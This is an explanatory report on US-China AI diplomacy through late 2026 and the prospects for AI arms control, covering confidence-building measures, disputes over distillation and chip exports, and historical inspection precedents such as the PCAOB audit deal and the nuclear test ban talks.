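# US-China AI arms control: trust, mutual inspection and how suspicion spreads from detected anomalies

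## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and what is missing for arms control?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their governments have talked, on and off, about its dangers. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue, to open a channel for AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit AI development in either country, and neither had given the other a right to inspect its AI facilities. Proposals for an agreement with both limits and inspections take most of their vocabulary from arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union.

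### Basic terms

Arms control means agreement between rivals to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

A confidence-building measure is a more modest, voluntary step, such as a hotline or an advance notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline that gave their leaders a quick way to reach each other but did not lead either side to scrap any missiles.

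Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the other party keeps an agreement. Judging the evidence can be harder than collecting it. For example, a photograph may show a long crate leaving a missile factory, but someone still has to decide whether the crate holds a banned missile or a permitted one.

States gather some of this evidence from outside, using their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which are known as national technical means. The classic example is counting missile silos from orbit. Other evidence requires an on-site inspection, in which inspectors from the other side or from an international body visit a facility. Mutual inspection means that each country inspects the other. Under the 1987 treaty, for example, American inspectors monitored a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

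The most important distinction here is between an anomaly and a violation. An anomaly is a finding that does not fit what a country has declared and that nobody has yet explained. An example would be a foreign satellite recording more heat from a data centre than the site's declared electricity use could produce. The declared figure may be out of date, a neighbouring factory may be adding to the heat reading, or the site may contain a hall full of undeclared chips. A violation is conduct that the agreement forbids, such as running those chips. If the inspecting state treats the heat as a sign of cheating when the other country was complying, that is a false alarm.

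Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. A data centre with 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips is one example. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert counts of other chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

Most proposals for limiting AI start by counting compute because chips are easier to track than models or training methods. A trained model is a set of files that an employee could copy, and a better training method may be an idea in a researcher's head. Advanced chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies. A large training run needs many thousands of them, in buildings with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions.

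### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Researchers at Fudan University trace the official dialogue to the summit that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials then met in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting produced no joint commitment. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American pressure on their AI sector, including export controls on chips. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, rather than from the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance.

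The first substantive agreement between the United States and China about AI came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the phrase from the US readout (a government's own summary of a meeting). It remains their clearest agreement about AI, partly because it is so narrow. It covers one decision, and the United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep that decision under human control. The statement included no means of checking compliance, and little further cooperation followed for a year and a half, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

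Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said this (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). Guo's announcement, as Xinhua reported it, included no date or agenda.

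Over the summer, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media attacked an American executive's call for slower development as "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The tone softened in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The American side proposed a dialogue, which Lonergan describes as a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the aim was to move from opacity towards transparency.

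China's commerce ministry counted this round as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). A foreign ministry department had led China's side in Geneva, but finance and trade officials ran this process, which covered AI alongside tariffs. This arrangement gives the AI talks senior attention and a regular calendar, but it also ties them to a trade truce that could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

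After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, both governments published lists of outcomes, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both lists include two items on AI: a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with a further exchange due by or in November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell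 the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump told NBC that the two favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that on the same trip Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

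Bessent was more specific a day later, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He counted the understanding among the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

### Where the two accounts differ

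American and Chinese wording can be compared for the September and November meetings. The American wording for September comes from the White House list quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American wording for Shenzhen is Bessent's, and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

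| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | "AI always remains under human control" |

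"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the first and third rows probably describe the same thing. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list published the same day uses "AI" throughout, as does the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting. The discrepancy is minor, and agreeing to the term may have been only a courtesy to Trump that Chinese officials saw no need to repeat at home. But in technical writing "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people, so an official who did not want to report a malfunction in an ordinary military program could argue that no "SI incident" had occurred.

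The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Xi's statement covers all AI, and Xinhua's summary presents it as something the two countries "should" ensure by strengthening communication. The summary does not mention military decisions. As far as published accounts show, Chinese officials have not contradicted Bessent, and such summaries often leave things out. Still, the claim that China accepted a rule on military AI rests on one American official's television interview.

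Bessent also gave the rule in more than one form. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then in the same sentence ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a "major military operation". A rule about any military decision might forbid a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than a crew could react, while a rule about major operations would not. It is also unclear what involvement means, since an officer might approve each target or might approve a plan the night before. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

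Whether the exchange due in November took place depends on what the two governments meant by "exchange". The Korea Times apparently took it to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, in which case it happened and produced Trump's undefined guardrails and the understanding that Bessent described. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, took the Chinese statement to mean a dialogue specifically about AI. It is not publicly clear whether officials held a separate round of that kind. Neither Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks in the Reuters report mention one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

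### Why this is not arms control

Lonergan, writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, judged the September dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures. Such measures can make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk that an accident or a misreading escalates. The dialogue and channel are not arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them.

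The September steps do not seem to amount to arms control, mainly because they limit nothing. A country could double its compute, or put AI into every part of its armed forces, and still comply. It could even keep quiet about a serious accident, because the published texts do not define an incident or require countries to report one. The lack of verification matters less, since arms control can exist without it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors.

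The Shenzhen understanding's promise never to launch a major operation without a human would, if it were binding, limit how a state uses a weapon, which is what arms control does. So far it has no published text or agreed definitions. It would also be unusually hard to verify, because a strike that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that software launched. Counting chips would not help, since the proof would be in the logs and procedures of a command system, which armed forces guard about as closely as anything they have.

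Lonergan describes a tradeoff that helps explain why both governments stopped where they did. Both worry about AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and China warned of "strategic miscalculation" in a 2021 position paper. But both also expect AI to bring large military advantages, and a hotline does not hinder either of them in pursuing those. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. In the interview about human control, Bessent also insisted that American labs must keep their lead. Meanwhile, the two governments were quarrelling over chip exports and the alleged copying of American models.

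These measures require little of either government, but they could still help in a crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who already know each other and have a number to call are better placed when something goes wrong. But a state that meant to race ahead in secret could sign up to every one of these measures without changing its plans, so signing them is weak evidence of restraint. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the Washington summit as having ended "without a formal AI agreement", and the lists that the two governments published hours later did not amount to one.

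An agreement that did limit AI would also need a defined limit, declarations of what each side has, a way to check them, and an understanding of what happens when a check finds an anomaly. The last of these is easy to neglect before inspections begin. For example, the two countries might sign a cap on compute and exchange lists of their data centres. An American satellite might then detect heat from a large computing site in a Chinese province where the list shows none, or Chinese inspectors in Texas might count fewer chips than the operator declared. Either finding might have an innocent explanation, but the two governments would need to know how to respond before they had it.

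## What does each government already suspect, and what inspections has it accepted?

How a government interprets an undeclared hall of AI chips depends partly on what it already believes about the other side. American officials believe Chinese companies copy American AI models and evade US export rules. Many Chinese strategists believe Washington uses both safety talk and chip controls to keep China behind. Even so, both countries have let foreign inspectors in, sometimes when relations were bad.

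### Copied models and smuggled chips

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The technique is legitimate, but American AI companies bar competitors from using it on their models. Complaints about Chinese firms go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's systems, according to Just Security. In April 2026 the White House complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

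On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since at least late 2024, and of using a grey market of resellers to hide where their requests came from. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe it saves them much of the time and money needed to build a frontier model.

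The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state. They wrote that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered or helped them. Some of their dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 only that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The confusion over dates does not refute the main charge, but it gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the whole document.

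Distillation breaks a company's terms of use, not a promise China has made to the United States, so it is weak evidence that China would cheat on a treaty. If the agencies are right, it does show that large Chinese firms will conceal their activity to get around an American restriction, and that Beijing will probably let them. Distillation would also weaken any limit on compute, because a developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers needs less compute. A country could therefore respect the limit and still catch up.

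The complaints about chips are similar. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, describe a case from February 2025. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where machines containing restricted Nvidia chips would end up. They also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. A customer who rents chips this way has nothing to smuggle, because the chips can stay in a data centre abroad while the work travels over the internet. (An AI model largely wrote the part of the article that covers these cases, as Dodge and Hochberg disclose, though it gives a reference for each.)

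Their main argument is that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They expect that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that China gains if everyone slows down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence for this intention is mostly historical, drawn from China's record on trade agreements, Germany's after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear treaties. They also think inspections would fail, because the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, but this relies on the same export controls whose leaks they describe.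 They believe stricter enforcement could preserve the American advantage for up to ten years.

Other Americans doubt that China is sincere about safety at all. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks its stated concerns are a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad", according to *MAD problem* (2026). The article offers some support for this view. People familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks said the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

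### Safety talk as containment

Chinese officials could explain that refusal by saying that if the United States is trying to stop China from building advanced AI, it is odd for it to ask China to discuss how to build it safely. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that the American-led approach to AI is widely seen in China as an exclusive club that uses the language of security to hide an intent to contain China. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours cooperation.

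Some in China also worry that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain the country's technical secrets, according to *MAD problem*. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out in the same article that data for monitoring safety are hard to separate from information that helps developers. For example, a test of whether a model can design a pathogen also shows how good the model is at biology.

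Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the magazine that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. Stronger foreign powers forced China to open ports and give up territory in the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century. That history has left officials wary of deals that might slow the country's development or keep it in second place. A freeze on compute at today's levels would apply equally to both countries, but it would leave the United States with more compute.

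Zhao's strategists and Dodge and Hochberg therefore fear opposite outcomes from a freeze. If both countries kept to it, it would preserve the American lead, as the Chinese strategists fear, but if only the United States did, China would catch up, as Dodge and Hochberg expect. They disagree largely about who would comply, which inspections could in principle help to settle.

Some American proposals give China grounds for its suspicion. Dodge and Hochberg say openly that the United States should deny AI capability to China as broadly as possible. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, who wants safety agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American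 lead as large as possible. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety talks to press China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download, because Beijing would see this as a covert attempt to hold back its industry.

Suspicion has also spread to the products themselves. In September Xiao wrote that China's national vulnerability database had reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba had then banned its staff from using the model. In their September advisory, the American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of distillation. A Chinese customer who gets a bad answer from an American model now has some reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

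Chinese companies have been wary of American visitors too. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, toured Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai but could not get meetings with several technology companies. Sputnik's *美国会下属机构访华想参观中国科技企业被拒* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, cited unnamed analysts who thought that anything an executive said could end up in the commission's annual report and be used to justify new restrictions. This fear was reasonable, because the commission had called for tighter export controls the year before. Inspectors of an AI agreement would face the same reluctance if their findings could also be used to put companies on a sanctions list.

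### Cooperating without trust

Xiao argues that the United States and China can still work together on narrow problems. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she proposes emergency contact points between agencies, a joint technical working group and cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminals. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, and criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda.

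*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports the terms on which Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks China might cooperate. The exchange must be reciprocal, limited to high-risk issues such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and open to developing countries. Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. These terms could allow inspections, but probably not ones that apply only to Chinese data centres and follow a checklist written by Americans.

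In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", which would do without a binding agreement for now. Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, and the two would share some methods for testing dangerous capabilities. He would not trade chips for safety promises because he expects a half-hearted concession to achieve little. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want a regular exchange of technical practices rather than a negotiation.

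Parallel action is easier to start than arms control because neither government has to believe the other, but it also gives each less evidence of what the other is doing. Sheehan says conversations often reveal whether officials have thought seriously about a risk. He is probably right, but a government can understand a risk well and still take it in secret. He accepts that parallel action may prove insufficient. For now, these advocates of cooperation in both countries are asking for much less than mutual inspection.

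Xiao suggests a cultural reason why China might be hard to persuade to accept inspection. In her account, Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency build trust, while Chinese diplomacy holds that trust must exist before cooperation begins. That may be generally true, but China has also accepted American inspectors when trust was very low. In August 2022 it broke off climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Three weeks later it signed an agreement to let American inspectors examine the work of Chinese auditors.

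### Auditors' files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. For years China kept the board's inspectors out. A 2009 Chinese rule restricted access to audit documents on national security grounds, and a pilot programme that began in 2016 soon stalled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In 2020 Congress passed a law to bar companies from trading in the United States if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row.

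On 26 August 2022, China signed an agreement with the PCAOB that let the board choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete work papers and interview everyone involved (PCAOB, *China Agreement*, 2022). To test these terms, the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they inspected two firms and eight audits, including kinds that China had previously put off limits. PCAOB (2022) reported that the Chinese authorities had withheld nothing, and in December the board withdrew its earlier finding of obstruction.

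The threat of delisting was probably the main reason for the change. About 170 Chinese companies were at risk, according to Yiu's *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records*. It also helped that each government could describe the deal in its own way. The American side stressed that it could freely choose which audits to inspect, while the Chinese regulator stressed reciprocity and said that Chinese officials would hand over the documents and take part in the interviews. The two governments did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders could not check either description against it.

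The inspectors found many faults in the audits. They did not treat these as a sign of bad faith, because the board works in more than 50 jurisdictions and the type and number of faults matched what it had seen on first inspections elsewhere. Inspectors making a first visit to a data centre under an AI agreement would have no such comparison, so they would not know how many discrepancies an honest operator usually has.

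The arrangement has lasted, but the Americans have new doubts. In September 2025 George Botic, then the board's acting chair, said in *Financial Statement Auditors* that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm they had examined in China and Hong Kong. He added that most of the roughly 70 mainland companies that had gone public in the United States that year used auditors based outside China. In February 2026 the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). That October the board's new chairman spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*).

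A frontier data centre would be harder to open to inspectors than audit files. Audit files can embarrass a state-owned company, but a data centre may hold the weights of a country's best model (the numbers that make it work) and perhaps military projects. In 2022, the pressure was also only on the Chinese side, because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. Mutual inspection would need something that made American AI companies just as willing to admit Chinese inspectors.

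It would also need qualified people with the power to act. The audit board has its own inspectors and legal authority. Neither government has an equivalent for frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has much of the expertise but no power to regulate. China has no evaluator with clear authority.

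### Exported machines

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether sensitive American goods are where they should be. These visits need the host government's cooperation. China allowed none for over two years before October 2022, according to a BIS official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

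WorldECR's *33 China-based companies added to BIS Unverified List* (2022) reported that BIS put 33 Chinese organisations on the list in February 2022, partly as a signal to Beijing. The list warns exporters to take extra care. The standoff continued, so in October BIS set deadlines for checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that a company BIS cannot check within 60 days goes on the Unverified List. If the host government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American technology. In the following year BIS completed more than 130 checks in China.

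American officials credited the deadlines. The end of China's pandemic border controls may also have helped, since the period without checks overlapped with them and many of the new checks came after China reopened in January 2023. But Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, was already reporting "better behavior" on 6 December 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022), so the deadlines probably contributed. Companies also stood to gain from a successful visit, since BIS removed 27 organisations from the Unverified List after verifying them (*US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*).

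These checks are the closest thing the two countries have to a count of AI chips. An official can look at a server, read its serial number and compare it with the export papers. The official learns where the server is that day, but much less about who is using it over the internet or for what. The checks also cover only goods under American export controls, so they would not cover a data centre full of Chinese-made chips. BIS both carries out the checks and decides on the penalties, which gives Chinese companies the same reason for caution they had with the congressional commission.

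### Chemical plants and nuclear laboratories

Americans go to China for audit inspections and end-use checks, but both countries accept chemical weapons inspections on the same terms. Both were founding members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans the weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared industrial plants in both countries. They verified the destruction of the last declared American stockpile in 2023, and in China they have overseen the destruction of munitions that the Japanese army abandoned in the Second World War.

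This was acceptable because the inspectors work for an international body rather than a rival government, and because the rules include managed access, which lets a state shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. The United States also gave up little, since in 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile. Even so, American lawmakers let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred samples from leaving the country for analysis.

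Routine visits have continued, apart from interruptions during the pandemic. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects, but no member used that right in the first 25 years. China and the United States have therefore shown that they will open sites they have declared, but there is little evidence of whether either would open a suspected covert project. Data centres would also be harder to inspect than chemical sites, because banned chemicals can leave traces that a laboratory can identify, whereas a chip looks the same whatever it has computed. And neither government has decided that it can do without advanced AI.

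The exchanges between nuclear laboratories in the 1990s came closer to the work an AI agreement would need. From the middle of the decade, scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with their Chinese counterparts on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on ways to verify arms control. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated some of the equipment in Beijing. Both sides wanted to protect nuclear material from theft, and each chose what to show, so neither had to open a working weapons site. Engineers could test seals, cameras and chip counters in a similar way at a purpose-built site, long before anyone inspected a working data centre.

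The exchanges ended in 1999, after a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and described scientific contacts between the laboratories as a security risk. China denied the theft. Nothing discovered about the joint work on nuclear security caused the break. Cooperation on civilian nuclear security resumed the following decade, and a joint training centre opened in Beijing in 2016, but the original programme between the weapons laboratories did not survive. The distillation dispute could also end joint work on AI verification, even if the inspectors had found nothing wrong.

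## Why might a state refuse inspection even when it is not cheating?

An honest government may refuse inspection, even though inspectors could confirm that it was keeping its word, because they would see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Someone counting the chips in a data centre would also learn where the power lines enter the building, and perhaps which military office uses it. From outside, this refusal looks the same as one meant to hide cheating.

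### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why states rarely agree to stop arms races, even though an agreement would save both sides money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they argue that a state can remove this fear by letting the other side inspect. They therefore try to explain why states so often don't allow inspection.

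In one model, a state could build up its arms and another state wants to prevent this. The first state can stay closed, so that the second has to rely on satellites and spies, or it can admit inspectors, who make secret arming easier to detect. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race. An agreement that relies on inspections therefore has to let inspectors see enough to detect secret arming, but not so much that the inspected state's security suffers.

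The transparency requirement is that inspections must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. If τ is the chance that inspectors detect a secret effort to arm in a given period, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in that period, k is its cost, and G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, and δ discounts the future. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the expected loss, because the reward ends if the new weapons appear or inspectors find the effort first.

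The security requirement is that the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather use the knowledge than keep the agreement:

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is the payoff the inspecting state could expect from using what it has learned to attack or race, so it tends to rise with τ. The terms in k, N and V give the payoff the inspected state could expect from expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, where N is its payoff if the effort succeeds and V is its payoff if it fails. The 1 is the value of the current period, and 1/(1 − δ) is the total value the two states can share over time. If their expected payoffs from breaking the agreement add up to more than that total, no division would satisfy both.

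The first requirement sets a minimum for τ and the second a maximum. Where satellites and spies are not enough, an agreement is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. Suppose a 60 per cent chance of detection would deter cheating. If a state can safely allow inspections that give an 80 per cent chance, an agreement is possible. If inspections become dangerous above a 40 per cent chance, no agreement is possible, although both sides would be better off with one. When inspection is mutual, the condition must hold for both countries, so a severe trade-off for either is enough to prevent an agreement.

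In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that enough access would expose any cheating, which may not be true of AI, since looking at a chip does not show what it is computing. The model also assumes that inspectors never mistake innocent activity for arming. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would not change their results much, but that frequent ones would make agreements harder to sustain because honest states would sometimes be punished.

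In one historical case, Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections between the world wars because they might reveal that stocks of war material were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces.

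### Twenty inspections or three

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Their instruments could detect explosions in the air but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. For a time they asked for 20 visits a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces that number to the idea of checking a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory.

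In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*. In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy that he would accept two or three. He seems to have believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested between two and four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already down from twelve to twenty.

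In February 1963, the Americans came down to seven inspections a year. Kennedy would consider six or even five, although his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, saw no evidence that the Soviet Union would accept that (Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*). In April, according to a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the American and British ambassadors offered a new formula, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years. That is just over four a year, which left the two sides only about two inspections a year apart.

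The two sides never agreed on inspections. In July Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would accept none at all, not "even 2 or 3", according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. On 25 July the negotiators initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal and, as Burr and Montford observe, became routine.

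The Soviet fear of espionage was probably genuine. A secret 1963 paper written for the American arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman cite, judged that the main Soviet worry was military, because inspectors travelling through the country might identify targets for a strike on its nuclear forces. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". American behaviour also gave him reason to worry. President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society, and in May 1960 Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory.

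Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. This would have protected a secret factory along the route, but he acknowledged that it would not help if the tremor under investigation came from beside a missile base.

The trade-off was one of several obstacles. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. Some of the American demand for inspections also came from new data that wrongly suggested underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had thought in 1958.

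### What a refusal shows

Wiesner did not know why Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections a year. He thought the Soviet Union might not want a test ban, Khrushchev might be bargaining hard, or domestic politics might prevent him from offering more. Khrushchev would also have refused if he had planned to test in secret.

Refusing inspection is weak evidence of cheating if honest states often refuse too. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 states in 100 are cheating, and that 90 per cent of cheating states and 60 per cent of honest ones refuse inspection. Then 18 cheating states and 48 honest states refuse, so a refusal raises the chance that a state is cheating only from 20 to 27 per cent. If only 5 per cent of honest states refused, the chance would rise to 82 per cent. Before the 2003 war, senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden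 weapons, reasoning as if honest states rarely refused inspection.

What the state has refused also matters. Coe and Vaynman report that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look guilty. In the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, American officials proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then concluded that they could not accept these themselves. A useful test for an AI agreement would be whether the country demanding access to a data centre would grant the same access at home.

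A state may refuse inspection merely to avoid embarrassment. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its armed forces were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, which helped persuade it to accept inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty.

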